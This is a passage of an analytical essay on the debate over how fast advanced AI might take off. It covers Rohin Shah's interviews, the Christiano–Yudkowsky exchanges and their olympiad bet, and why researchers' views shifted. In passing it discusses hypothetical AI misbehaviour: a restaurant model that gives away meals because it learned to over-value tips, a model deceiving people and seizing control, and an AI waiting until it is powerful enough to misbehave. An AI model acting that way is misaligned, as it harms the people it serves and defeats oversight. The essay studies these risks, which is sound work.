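Shah explained his position at length in an interview on 6 August 2019, published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) did nothing more to prevent it. He assumed that the AI safety field would vanish but that its past work and conscientious AI researchers would remain. He had not adjusted the estimate for what other researchers thought. Bergal, one of his interviewers, called the figure unusually large in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (2019).

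Gradual development was his main reason. He expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they could fail catastrophically, and he expected researchers to fix the underlying faults instead of patching the symptoms. For example, he said that researchers did a great deal of work on fairness after people noticed that AI systems could be unfair. This example shows that a visible fault attracts research, but not that researchers will fix it before a more dangerous system arrives.

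He had two further reasons:

- He thought AI would become easier to understand as it grew more powerful, because it would learn concepts that people also use, such as deception or three-dimensional space.
- He doubted that future systems would divide neatly into a goal and a general intelligence that pursues it, as many of the classic arguments assume.

Shah was far more pessimistic about a sudden takeoff. If AI went from below human level to 10,000 times human level within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70%, perhaps more. He trusted this number even less than his others, because he couldn't picture such a world.

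Shah said only that gradual takeoff was much more likely than sudden takeoff, but his two estimates imply an upper limit on the probability he gave a sudden one. If a sudden takeoff has a 70% chance of ending in catastrophe and the total chance of catastrophe is 10%, a sudden takeoff can be at most about 14% likely, even if gradual takeoff is perfectly safe. That is less than half of Christiano's figure. But Shah had first put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at "80 to 90%", and at 80% the limit rises to about 29%.

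#### What would change his mind?

When the interviewers asked what evidence might change his mind, Shah suggested historical studies of how people had dealt with new technologies, or research into how AI researchers handle problems. Either could change his view of whether the AI community would fix faults by default. If evolution turned out to have built a lot of knowledge into human brains, he would expect general AI to take longer to arrive. He couldn't think of any plausible evidence that would convince him that an AI would turn on people without ever having tried to deceive them.

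Shah said that MIRI apparently still believed in a fast takeoff, and that although he had no clear picture of its reasons, he expected they would move him towards that view. By the logic of Christiano's reply to his own critic, this is an odd position, because someone who expects an argument to move him should move a little before hearing it. Soon afterwards Shah partly took back this prediction, saying that he disagreed with MIRI about so much that its reasons might not move him.

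By 2020 he no longer expected arguments for fast takeoff to change his mind. In the comments on the write-up of his conversation with Filan, he said he expected to find either that proponents meant something compatible with his own view, or that their claims didn't fit how he believed the world works. He also said he struggled to imagine a coherent world with a fast takeoff, and that he most likely didn't understand what its proponents meant. He did think that if fast takeoff was plausible at all, it was by far the most important question for deciding what AI safety researchers should work on.

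A commenter asked Shah for a concrete example of the early failures he was counting on. He imagined a company that uses a language model to take restaurant orders. Customers discover that it gives them free meals if they tell it a sad story about a breakup. The company expects the model to adapt, but two days later the trick still works and has cost millions of dollars, so people take over the job. After a few months, engineers find that the model could influence tips but not prices during training, so it learned to value tips a hundred times as much as other money. It gives away meals because customers who trick it often feel guilty and tip generously. Safety researchers recognise the fault as one that could be dangerous in a more capable system.

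The commenter worried that several months is a long time even in a slow takeoff. Shah answered that he had deliberately chosen an early example, from before the economy started to accelerate. He expected useful failures later too, but found it harder to predict how people would respond to them. He was therefore least certain about the period when failures would be most dangerous.

Another commenter expected sudden jumps when companies find a method that scales better and give it 10,000 times as much computing power. Shah asked why a company wouldn't first try it with a hundred times as much, since that would add only 1% to the cost. Shah's reply is a good one if the company looks for danger at the intermediate step and can recognise it.

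The first commenter then described a company with a new model the size of a human brain. The model still makes silly mistakes, but the company expects it to be very profitable. MIRI warns that the model may already be deceiving people and able to take over the world. The company replies that jumps are unlikely and that there have been no serious early failures, and deploys it. Shah thought the scenario quite likely. He said he would probably make similar arguments, though he would base them on how much AI had improved with earlier increases in scale, and would also ask how cautious to be when the stakes were so high. If he is wrong about gradual progress, such arguments could lead a company to deploy a model that proves fatal. The commenter became more worried that belief in slow takeoff was so widespread.

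#### The 80,000 Hours interview

In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, Shah said there were now enough examples of AI development to say that it proceeds fairly smoothly, so a model was unlikely to be unexpectedly capable. He and the research group Epoch AI had combined many tests into a single score for each model released since 2020, and the scores rose in roughly a straight line.

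Shah expected an intelligence explosion eventually. He thought the first AI systems able to automate AI research would probably be inefficient, exploring many dead ends that a human would avoid, and might cost more than human researchers. He expected the explosion to begin as their cost fell, and to take years rather than months from when AI barely matched human researchers. He guessed that reaching that point might itself take a decade, a slower timetable than Christiano gave in 2026.

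He also told Wiblin that what first worried him was the difficulty of overseeing AI systems whose arguments people can't follow, a problem that doesn't require a sudden jump. When Wiblin asked why his forecasts had barely moved, he said that AI progress had been reasonably close to what he had long expected. For example, he had thought since at least 2019 that powerful AI would need reinforcement learning, so the reasoning models that startled other people hadn't surprised him much.

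He now said that an AI might wait to misbehave until it had enough power to succeed, and that safety methods have to work even then. He seemed to take this danger more seriously than in 2019, but he still expected researchers to see many of the underlying problems in advance.

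## Who read the arguments and still expected a sudden jump?

The best-known people who still expected a sudden takeoff worked at MIRI. They published no full reply to Christiano's 2018 essay for more than three years, until Yudkowsky answered it in late 2021 in a series of written discussions with Christiano. By then a few people outside MIRI had also read the case for gradual takeoff and become less convinced of it.

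### MIRI's silence

In April 2019, a LessWrong user asked for rebuttals to the arguments against fast takeoff that Christiano and AI Impacts had published 14 months earlier. The user had seen no convincing response from an established researcher, and wrote that the longer this continued, the less likely they thought it was that believers in fast takeoff were right.

Rob Bensinger, who handled communications for MIRI, replied that its silence didn't mean agreement. Yudkowsky, Soares and others still disagreed with Christiano and thought the disagreement mattered. They hadn't written a response because their view had many parts to explain and MIRI was trying to save its researchers' time for other work. Bensinger didn't want anyone to stop thinking about takeoff while waiting for a response.

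There is no reason to doubt this explanation, but the silence probably affected what people believed. Another participant in the thread basically accepted the arguments for continuous takeoff, but hadn't fully adopted the conclusion because many people still believed in a fast one. This person was surprised that nobody had responded in more than a year, and most of their work now assumed a continuous takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo later complained that Christiano had won "by default", because Christiano wrote detailed posts while Yudkowsky and Bostrom stopped arguing for their scenarios.

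By then, MIRI had offered only a few short comments from 2018. Yudkowsky thought Grace's post raised the level of the debate a lot. But he didn't see why "evolution wasn't aiming at technology" was an answer to the observation that human ancestors got better at technology very quickly.

Soares thought the word "discontinuity" usually misrepresented his view. He expected that different people would build AI in different ways, and that some of their systems would improve extremely steeply when they first came online. He compared them to Google's search engine, which must have improved very steeply between not working and working a little. Grace replied that she had always used "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than the previous one, rather than a jump while a single system is learning. The word seems to fit Soares's view fairly well under that definition, since a new system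 that improves that steeply would soon be far ahead of the old one.

The longest argument for a jump in the 2019 thread came from a commenter who wasn't confident there would be one. The commenter imagined copying a 12-year-old's mind many times and giving the copies 1,000 years to study the internet. They thought these copies would probably produce nothing of value, whereas copies of a 19-year-old might produce extremely useful research. Somewhere between those ages, the copies become mature enough to divide up the work sensibly and change their plans as they learn. The commenter found it plausible that this ability is more or less all-or-nothing, but admitted that it might develop gradually. An AI that acquired it would already have the whole internet to learn from.

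Applied here, Christiano's usual reply is that developers would first build a version that learns this way slowly or expensively. But that doesn't settle how long the slow version would exist before the fast one.

### Surprises that look smooth afterwards

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky goes through *Takeoff speeds* section by section and then debates Christiano, who wrote it. One of his main complaints is that people can nearly always find precursors in hindsight. After any fast takeoff, he says, somebody could point to earlier systems that foreshadowed it, but that wouldn't mean those systems had changed the world or that anyone had been ready.

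Christiano replied that Yudkowsky kept claiming credit for surprises without having predicted anything. If smooth trends were such a bad guide, Christiano argued, Yudkowsky should be able to name in advance some areas where they would fail.

In a follow-up discussion a week later, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tested this on Go by trying to work out how surprising DeepMind's programs should have been. Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year between 1980 and 2015. Christiano estimated that an early version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best program from about four years earlier, which is close to the trend.

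DeepMind's later system, AlphaZero, was much further ahead. Christiano put it about 3,200 points above the 2012 program on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took roughly five, which put AlphaZero about 11 years ahead of the trend. Some of the gain came from better hardware, and he thought that DeepMind's method exaggerated differences between very strong programs. He had first suggested that AlphaZero was about five years ahead, but his final guess was about ten, which he agreed was a lot bigger.

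Ten years is just enough to count as a moderate jump by AI Impacts' standard, so Yudkowsky was right that something unusual had happened. He also suspected that someone had searched for a measure that made Go look predictable in hindsight. That suspicion was less fair, because Christiano's graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014 and his final estimate used Elo, the measure Yudkowsky had asked for.

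Christiano attributed the jump to how little anyone had spent on Go before DeepMind. He thought of AI as an industry, like semiconductors or aircraft, in which innovations start small and matter more as more companies work on them. Yudkowsky thought of the first dangerous AI as an innovation like the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and thought a few people might build it while most of the money was going elsewhere.

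Yudkowsky borrowed an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who says that innovators have to believe in "secrets", things that somebody could know but most people don't. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano's argument depends on there being no secrets about how to build AGI. Many investors would have to recognise every profitable path and already be funding it, so that nobody could spend a billion dollars on the crucial path before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Yudkowsky could imagine such a world, but thought that it would also have had vaccine factories ready on the first day of the Covid-19 pandemic.

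This is a good description of what Christiano has to assume, and he more or less accepted it. He expected the world to be investing trillions of dollars in AI before the critical period, and said his view would get closer to Yudkowsky's if spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. But heavy spending doesn't guarantee that rivals keep up. Yudkowsky pointed out that competitors with billions to invest hadn't caught up with TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker.

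### Would the economy give any warning?

Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep most AI out of the economy until it was too late. By 2021 scientists could design a vaccine in a day, but companies needed years to get permission to sell one, so an AI that designed it in an hour would save almost no time. He said a self-driving car that could handle 99% of situations was nearly worthless, although people in a freer country might build new cities with fenced-off roads for it. He therefore expected economic growth to stay on its usual path until an AI was powerful enough to ignore human institutions.

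Christiano replied that he expected explosive growth to begin in factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment and above all computing hardware, rather than in houses and medicine. He doubted that every country would forbid all five. Cotra added that a lot of this work happens out of customers' sight in lightly regulated industries. For example, Google was already using AI to divide work among its chips, and programmers had begun to use Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model.

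Yudkowsky conceded that if the whole process of making chips came to rely on AI, with no human bottlenecks left, it would be a much more important part of a takeoff than he usually imagined.

Christiano's answer shows how people could get plenty of warning, but it does less to support his own definition of slow takeoff. Suppose, as in one of Yudkowsky's examples, that computing hardware makes up 2.5% of the world economy and then quadruples. If nothing else changes, world output rises by 7.5%. The sector would have to grow 41-fold to double world output by itself. So AI could visibly transform chipmaking for years, and the takeoff could still not count as slow by Christiano's definition because the rest of the economy hadn't caught up.

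### What made humans different?

Yudkowsky also returned to the example of humans and chimpanzees. He accepted that people who deliberately aim for general ability should get a somewhat different curve from evolution's. But he thought Christiano went from "this time will be different" to "this time will be smooth" without justifying the second claim.

A more specific disagreement emerged in the follow-up with Cotra. Christiano thought that humans differed from chimpanzees mainly in brain size, or the number of neurons. Yudkowsky thought that human ancestors had acquired better mental "software", which made a bigger brain worth having. He argued that if intelligence had simply grown with brain size, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, because their bodies could have supported a bigger brain more easily. Elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours. Cotra replied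 that elephant brains have fewer connections between neurons, and that intelligence may not have been very useful to a dinosaur.

Christiano had what seems a better reply. He argued that chimpanzees are exceptionally clever and that brain size had been growing faster and faster among both primates and birds, so whatever was special about human ancestors probably began long before they split from chimpanzees. If the crucial change came after the split, it would be a strange coincidence that it happened to one of the cleverest animals on Earth. Yudkowsky agreed that most of the necessary software was probably there before the split, but still thought that the last part made the difference.

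This matters for AI because Yudkowsky said he would find intelligence less frightening if evolution had produced it by steadily adding more of the same. It's also one of the few points in the discussion where he named evidence that might settle the question. He wanted to know how old the genes that shaped the human brain are, and whether they affected more than its size. Neither of them had that evidence at the time.

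### How long from the first self-improving AI to the last?

Christiano said that before anyone built an AI that could improve itself to superintelligence in two hours, somebody would build one that could do it in two years. Yudkowsky agreed, but they differed on whether the slower AI would appear more than two years before the faster one, in which case the slower AI would reach superintelligence first.

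Christiano guessed that the time an AI would need to reach superintelligence on its own would halve roughly every year. Getting from two years down to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so at that rate an AI that needed two years would finish long before anyone could build one that needed two hours. Yudkowsky expected a threshold below which an AI left to itself would never reach superintelligence, however long it ran, and just above which it might get there very quickly. As Cotra put it, they agreed that the time would drop at some point from infinity to a finite number, but Yudkowsky expected a small number and Christiano a large one.

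Cotra noted that Yudkowsky, who wasn't committed to a two-hour takeoff, had previously allowed for one lasting a couple of years, which was about what Christiano believed. In practice, Yudkowsky and Christiano often differed less over how long takeoff would last than over how much weaker systems would already have changed the world when it began.

### The search for a bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of the 2021 discussion looking for something to bet on. Christiano thought the world economy would very likely grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky doubted it, but he could win that bet only once the catastrophe had happened. Christiano also predicted the chipmaker Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky had no opposing view on that, so it didn't test their disagreement.

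Codex looked like a more promising subject for a bet. Christiano expected its income to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two years. That made a bet difficult, because someone who finds so many outcomes unsurprising can win only when something happens that the other person thought very unlikely.

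Yudkowsky and Christiano also misread each other. Yudkowsky listed three events he thought were likelier on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model, and the economy doubling in four years before the world ended. Christiano recognised only the last as his own prediction. He didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he thought a $10 trillion model would come after people had faced the danger from AI.

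The only bet Christiano and Yudkowsky found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition in which school students attempt six very hard problems. Christiano recorded the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano had started below 4%, but raised his estimate after looking through ten years of past exams and noticing that solving four problems was sometimes enough for gold.

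Yudkowsky gave an AI gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so a gold would count as two-to-one evidence for Yudkowsky's judgment. Christiano would gain much less if AI didn't win gold, because the 92% probability he gave that outcome was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano said in advance that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on how much effort people put in than on slow, smooth growth in model size.

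Yudkowsky won, as Christiano confirmed. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think had officially achieved gold-medal standard (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), two days after OpenAI published its own result. Both systems scored 35 points out of 42, solving the first five problems and missing the sixth (Willison, 2025).

He had said he would change his mind less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problem, which is usually the sixth. By his own rule, he should have raised his probability of a hard takeoff, though not all the way to 50%. He doesn't seem to have published a new figure.

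It's also doubtful that the gold medals were a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the winning systems realised potential already visible in earlier models. Its writer had said in March 2025 that existing models seemed to have much of what they needed for olympiad problems, though none was doing well on them then. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before the competition, solved one of the 2025 problems when allowed four attempts and earned a good part of the marks on two others. Yudkowsky might reply that people can always find precursors afterwards, but this writer had spotted them several months before the result.

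Christiano had warned that the bet wasn't a good test of continuous progress, because few people had invested in proving theorems by computer and there was almost no trend for AI to break. His view mainly concerned areas that attract a lot of money. A commenter who later reread the 2021 discussion thought Christiano's forecasts looked mildly better than Yudkowsky's overall. Christiano had expected large investment and revenue before AGI and a smooth improvement in coding, though he seemed to have been wrong about Nvidia. The commenter credited Yudkowsky with the olympiad bet, but found him hard to score because he had mostly avoided confident predictions.

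Yudkowsky, the best-known believer in sudden takeoff, also revised his view a little in response to recent AI progress, but in the opposite direction from the field. He told Christiano that the years from 2015 to 2020 had departed from Hanson's expectations even more than he himself had expected, and that he had been wrong about this. He thought Hanson's view implied smooth progress at games like Go, a rival program nearly as good as AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind built its own, and nothing as general as GPT-3, and that all three expectations had failed.

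### Readers who moved towards a jump

The commenter who found Christiano's 2018 post weaker than expected and moved away from continuous takeoff was probably Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI. The commenter promised a fuller reply later, and a participant in the 2019 thread reported that Mowshowitz wanted to write a rebuttal.

The comment invoked conservation of expected evidence, which is also the rule behind Christiano's reply to it. Under this rule, a person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might have after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

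When discussing the olympiad bet, Christiano gave a hard takeoff a 30% chance, and thought there was an 8% chance of a gold medal that would raise this to 50%. For his average estimate to stay at 30%, it has to fall to about 28% in the other 92% of cases. He can therefore consistently expect to lower his estimate much more often than he raises it, because the rise would be much larger than the fall.

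Mowshowitz, if it was him, knew Christiano's conclusion and thought well of his reasoning, so he must already have given gradual takeoff some credence because of arguments he hadn't read. When he read them, they didn't seem to answer the case for a jump as he understood it, so he had to give gradual takeoff less credence. The post also pointed him to some good arguments for fast takeoff that he hadn't properly considered. But he found Christiano's picture so implausible that he thought he had probably misunderstood it, which is a reason to change his view less. He said which way his view moved and why, but not where it started, so this is only part of a documented revision.

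Ngo was clearer about how much his view changed. He wrote in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that working through the chimpanzee argument had moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, because the considerations were speculative and covered a small part of what matters. He also doubted that settling the question would change much in AI safety, since Christiano's "slow" takeoff was much faster than anything most people outside the field expected. He wanted future work to class both men's views as fast takeoff and compare them with the view that AI will merely make the economy grow at a steeper but steady rate.

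### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with keen interest when it came out, and later helped write AI Impacts' historical study. In comments on LessWrong, he said that Christiano's and Grace's arguments had convinced him that a slow takeoff was possible and deserved serious attention, but not that Bostrom and Yudkowsky were probably wrong. He had planned to write a line-by-line rebuttal, but wrote a series of posts on related questions instead.

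His main objection was that people should argue about how long AI would take, in calendar time, to go from unimpressive to dangerous, rather than about whether progress would be continuous. If that took a few months, continuity would matter little. A commenter in the 2019 thread had made a similar point, adding that companies don't release a new leading system every day, so if progress was smooth but steep, each release could still be far ahead of the last.

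Kokotajlo also thought that growth in world output was a poor guide, because people might lose the ability to prevent a catastrophe before the economy sped up at all. He compared forecasting AI from economic growth to forecasting greenhouse gas emissions from the temperature record, which gets the causation backwards.

Kokotajlo also argued from his AGI timeline. If AGI arrives in 2030 after a slow takeoff of Christiano's kind, the economy should double between 2025 and 2028 and again in 2029. Writing in late 2021, Kokotajlo saw no sign of this coming. Christiano and Cotra had noticed the same tension and mostly concluded that AGI was further away, but Kokotajlo had independent reasons to expect it soon, so he mostly concluded that takeoff would be fast. Both inferences are sound, and which one someone draws depends on which belief they already held more firmly.

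He was unhappy with the debate, including his own part in it, because people kept trading historical comparisons rather than modelling how AI would develop. He moved further towards expecting fast takeoff when he tried to write out a detailed path in a story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Shlegeris had similarly reported that the only consistent path he knew how to write was a very fast one. This may be evidence about AI, or it may only show that fast takeoffs are easier to write about.

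In 2025, Kokotajlo and several co-authors published another scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence in less than a year. The AI systems speed up research more and more, so takeoff is extremely fast but doesn't depend on a single leap. This is consistent with his view that how long takeoff lasts matters more than how smooth it is.

Yudkowsky was no less alarmed in 2025, when he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The conclusion in the book's title doesn't show how sudden a takeoff he now expects, because he told Christiano in 2021 that everyone would still die even if AI first made a lot of money for a few years.

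### A poll of readers

Someone who read the 2021 discussion on LessWrong made a short survey to find out whether it had changed anyone's mind. Readers rated their views before and after reading on a scale from 1 (complete agreement with Christiano) to 9 (complete agreement with Yudkowsky). Across the 35 responses, the mean rose from 5.2 to 6.06 and the median from 5 to 7, a shift towards Yudkowsky.

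A change of 0.86 in the mean is fairly modest. Fifteen people moving two points each while the other twenty didn't move would produce it. The median moved further because it depends only on the middle value, so a few people moving from 5 to 7 can shift it by two points.

Unlike most evidence about opinion in the field, the survey compares the same people before and after reading, so new arrivals can't explain the difference. But respondents apparently gave both answers after they had finished reading, so the "before" figure is a recollection, and people who had just read a forceful argument may have misremembered their earlier views.

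The survey responses were anonymous, and nobody knows how many came from AI safety researchers. One respondent pointed out that the survey only reached people who had read a very long post, the third in a series of MIRI conversations, and then looked through the comments. These people were probably more interested in Yudkowsky's views than most of the field was. The starting average of 5.2 is therefore weak evidence that opinion was still evenly divided in 2021.

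Readers also disagreed about what the result meant. One wasn't surprised by it, because Yudkowsky had made lots of arguments while Christiano had mostly been trying to arrange a bet. Another said that Yudkowsky's new arguments should, on their own, have made his position seem more plausible, but that they had expected a stronger case and so should have moved away from him overall. The same reasoning had turned the 2018 reader against Christiano. A third hardly moved, and thought that someone who was confidently right wouldn't have been so reluctant to bet.

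## Did researchers change their minds, or did new people arrive with different views?

Some researchers changed their minds and some newcomers arrived with different views, but nobody collected data showing how much each contributed to the overall shift in views. Garfinkel argued about this with a colleague in his 2020 question session, and both relied on personal impressions. A survey from summer 2020 suggests that changes of mind were common among AI safety and governance researchers, though it had no direct question about takeoff speed.

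### The 2020 exchange

Someone asked Garfinkel whether effective altruists had deferred to each other too much about AI risk, or whether nobody had examined the arguments properly. He thought something had gone wrong but wasn't sure what. He remembered that a few years earlier, people concerned with the far future had felt strongly that AGI would probably come soon and suddenly. Some had even wondered whether it made sense to encourage doctorates in machine learning, because students might graduate too late to help. He thought his own views had differed from this only slightly, if at all.

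He was "pretty confident" that the average view had changed over the previous three years, with people giving lower probabilities to discontinuous progress and to AGI arriving very soon. Besides the arguments for gradual progress, he suggested other causes, including too much deference and a failure to notice how uncertain the field's prominent members were. He also said that many people with less gloomy views had joined and gained influence, but he didn't consider this a very fundamental explanation, and it leaves open why the newcomers thought differently.

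Max Daniel, who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, mostly didn't recognise this description. Most people he could think of who had considered views in 2017 on questions such as takeoff speed or the chance of catastrophe still held roughly the same views. He recalled one influential safety researcher who had expected AGI extremely soon in 2017 and expected it even sooner a year later. Daniel thought the change was that younger people with a background in machine learning had arrived, and they tended to agree with Christiano more than with MIRI. He named Shah, Adam Gleave and Garfinkel himself among those who had become prominent. He thought this was largely sociological, because the success of machine learning had led many more people to study it.

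Daniel had also watched people spend dozens of hours on organised conversations meant to help the two sides understand each other, and he thought these had largely failed. He had shared an office for months with people whose views he considered badly wrong, and had never discussed those views with them. His experience is a reason to doubt that talking changed many minds, but it's less relevant to people who changed their minds by reading, as the LessWrong users who replied to Christiano did. Daniel also acknowledged that others might have changed their minds earlier, or that he might rarely meet the people who had.

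Shah replied that his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's. He added that none of the people Daniel had named started in machine learning. Shah had been a doctoral student in programming languages, Gleave had worked on distributed computer systems, and Garfinkel was in international relations. Christiano, whom Shah included in case Daniel was counting him, had a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that they all chose research based on machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. He stressed this because he sometimes heard the disagreement attributed to people who like mathematics joining MIRI and people who like machine learning going elsewhere.

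Daniel accepted the correction and edited his comment to say that his sociological explanation did not fit at least these people. He still had the impression that more people with machine-learning backgrounds were arriving, but admitted that he had overstated the effect. He added that he was a counterexample himself, because he came from pure mathematics and had long been sceptical of MIRI's mathematical research.

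Shah's correction shows that Daniel was wrong about why these people disagreed with MIRI, but it does little to resolve the dispute, because they could still have moved the average by joining. Disagreeing with MIRI's research methods is also not the same as expecting a gradual takeoff. Shlegeris, for example, worked at MIRI and leaned towards a gradual takeoff.

Garfinkel and Daniel may also have been thinking of different people. Garfinkel was describing everyone in effective altruism who cared about the far future, while Daniel was thinking mostly of people he knew who had worked out a view. Shah had heard something Daniel hadn't, apparently the worry about doctorates, and suggested that this might reflect a difference between the San Francisco Bay Area and Europe.

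### How to divide up a change in an average

Economists have a similar problem when a country's average productivity rises. Existing firms may have improved, or better firms may have opened while worse ones closed. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, give a formula that separates these causes. Applied to researchers' opinions, it is:

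change in average = (stayers' later average − stayers' earlier average) + e × (entrants' average − stayers' later average) + l × (stayers' earlier average − leavers' average)

Here e is the fraction of the later group who were new, and l is the fraction of the earlier group who later left. The three parts are the contributions of people changing their minds, new people arriving and others leaving.

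Suppose that 100 researchers give a sudden takeoff an average probability of 60%. Over the next few years, 20 of them leave, and these 20 had averaged 80%. The other 80 move from 55% to 45%, and 120 new people join with an average of 25%. Stayers are now 40% of the group and entrants 60%, so the new average is 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 25 = 33%. The average has fallen by 27 points:

- **Changed minds:** 45 − 55 = −10
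- **Entry:** 0.6 × (25 − 45) = −12
- **Exit:** 0.2 × (55 − 80) = −5

Garfinkel and Daniel could both have described this invented field accurately. Garfinkel might have noticed that the average almost halved. But a typical researcher who stayed in the field moved by only ten points, and a friend could easily describe that as holding roughly the same view.

The ten points for changed minds are how far the average would have fallen if nobody had joined or left. If people had joined and left as they did but nobody had changed their mind, the stayers would still be at 55% and the later average would be 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 25 = 37%, a fall of 23 points instead of 27. In a field growing this fast, the people who were there at the start soon become a minority, so even large changes in their views have a limited effect on the later average.

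The split also depends on the method used. Melitz and Polanec compare entrants with stayers at the same date. One of the older methods they criticise compares every group with the earlier overall average, which here would assign only two of the 27 points to the stayers and 21 to the entrants. Melitz and Polanec's method seems better suited to the dispute because it isolates the change among people who stayed. But anyone who says "most" of the shift came from newcomers needs to say how they divided it.

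The starting date also makes a difference. Daniel counted Garfinkel as a newcomer, while Garfinkel counted himself among those who had changed their minds. Both descriptions can be true. If someone joins in 2016 expecting a jump and gives up that view by 2019, a comparison of 2014 with 2020 will include only their later view and count their change of mind as entry. In the invented case, the 120 entrants might all have arrived at 45% and then moved to 25%. The formula would give the same result, even though all 12 points of "entry" would come from people changing their minds after they joined.

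### What the testimony can and can't show

Garfinkel's and Shlegeris's accounts of their own views are evidence about whether researchers changed their minds. One good case is enough to refute the claim that nobody did, but explaining a large fall in the average takes many more. If four of the 80 stayers in the invented example each lowered their probability by 40 points, the stayers' average would fall by two points. A ten-point fall would require 20 people to move that far, or all 80 to move by ten points each. Anyone who moved the other way, as Ngo did slightly, would offset part of the fall.

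Public accounts are also a poor sample, because researchers have little reason to write a post when their confidence in a view drops from 60% to 50%, and even less when it hasn't changed. The few published cases could therefore come from a field where almost everyone's views shifted a little or one where almost nobody else's shifted at all.

Daniel's impression is also evidence about whether researchers changed their minds. Unlike the published cases, it covers everyone he knew with a considered view, including people who would never write about it. But he was reporting what other people believed, and he said that people who disagreed had sometimes stopped talking to each other, so he could have missed moderate changes.

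Some evidence shows only a researcher's later view, so it can't be assigned to any part of the formula. For example, Shah wrote in his Alignment Newsletter that he and the researchers in three other AI Impacts interviews all thought discontinuities were relatively unlikely. Their agreement isn't surprising, because they expected AI safety problems to be solved "by default".

Neither Garfinkel nor Daniel mentioned people leaving. If many researchers who expected a jump had left the field, its average view would have shifted away from a jump even if nobody who stayed had changed their mind. Nobody seems to have documented how often such researchers left, so the effect of departures is the hardest of the three to judge.

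#### When some people count for more

Daniel said that the range of views had changed among people whom others saw as "thought leaders". This measure gives more weight to prominent people than a simple average of researchers' views would. It can change when different people become prominent, even if nobody joins, leaves or changes their mind.

In a hypothetical field with only two writers, one gives a sudden takeoff a probability of 80% and the other gives it 20%. At first the 80% writer gets three quarters of the readers' attention, so the average weighted by attention is 65%. Later the 20% writer gets three quarters, and the weighted average falls to 35%, even though neither writer has changed their estimate and the simple average is still 50%.

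Melitz and Polanec allow for this by weighting each firm by its market share and dividing the stayers' part of the formula in two. One part measures change in the firms themselves, and the other measures market share moving between better and worse firms. For researchers, the equivalent of market share would be something like how often other people read and cite them. Christiano's growing prominence would count as a shift in that share, not as entry or a changed mind.

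### Who was in the field to begin with?

Tom Adamczewski's May 2019 essay *A shift in arguments for AI risk* is about arguments rather than people. He says that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* focused on alignment, assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and concluded that a catastrophe was likely. Christiano and Grace kept the focus on alignment but dropped the assumption of a jump. Other writers worried about people misusing AI, war between great powers, or competition eroding human values, none of which depends on a jump.

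People can change what they write about without changing what they believe. Adamczewski said it wasn't always clear which argument motivated whom. One reader thought that many people who prioritised AI because of a possible jump had always considered it less than 50% likely, but likely enough to prepare for. If these people later started writing about gradual scenarios, the published arguments would change a lot even if their estimate of a jump's likelihood stayed the same.

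Another reader suggested that the field's boundary had moved. This reader wrote that some people in 2010 surely already thought the main danger was bad people using AI, and that they hadn't "popped into existence" since then but were now "inside the fence more than before".

This complicates the compositional account. Suppose a field's 100 recognised members give a jump an average probability of 60%, while 50 other people working on related questions give it an average of 15%. If everyone starts to count those 50 as AI safety researchers, the average falls to 45%. The formula counts this as entry, but the 50 were already working on related questions, so the training or age of a new generation doesn't explain the change.

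#### The people who drop out early

LessWrong users had a related debate in 2020 about why nearly everyone who has "engaged with the arguments" for AI risk seems to take the risk seriously. This agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because people who find the first round of arguments unconvincing usually stop there, while the rest go on to hear more. After a few rounds, most people who know the arguments well will accept them, whether or not the arguments are good. One participant remarked that most people who have seriously engaged with the case for a flat Earth presumably believe it.

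Another participant objected that people who stay should eventually hear the weaker arguments and the counterarguments too, and may end up with more accurate views than those who left. The objection is fair, but it holds only if those who stay keep an open mind long enough and the people with the best counterarguments haven't already left.

The same process could explain part of the shift in views on takeoff. A participant complained that prominent advocates of work on AI risk relied too heavily on one argument, such as fast takeoff, so a sceptic who left after hearing it might never learn of the other reasons for concern. Suppose that half of the people who hear about AI risk give a jump an 80% probability and the other half give it 20%. If a jump is the only reason given for working on AI safety, perhaps only the first half will join, and newcomers will average 80%. Once other reasons are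 given, both halves may join, and the newcomers' average will fall to 50%, even though the people who hear about AI risk have the same opinions as before.

If this happened, Christiano's and Grace's arguments may have changed the average view mainly by giving people who doubted a sudden jump a reason to stay in the field. The arguments would then have caused the shift without persuading anyone to stop believing in one. This makes the two explanations harder to separate, since the arguments people hear can also affect whether they enter the field.

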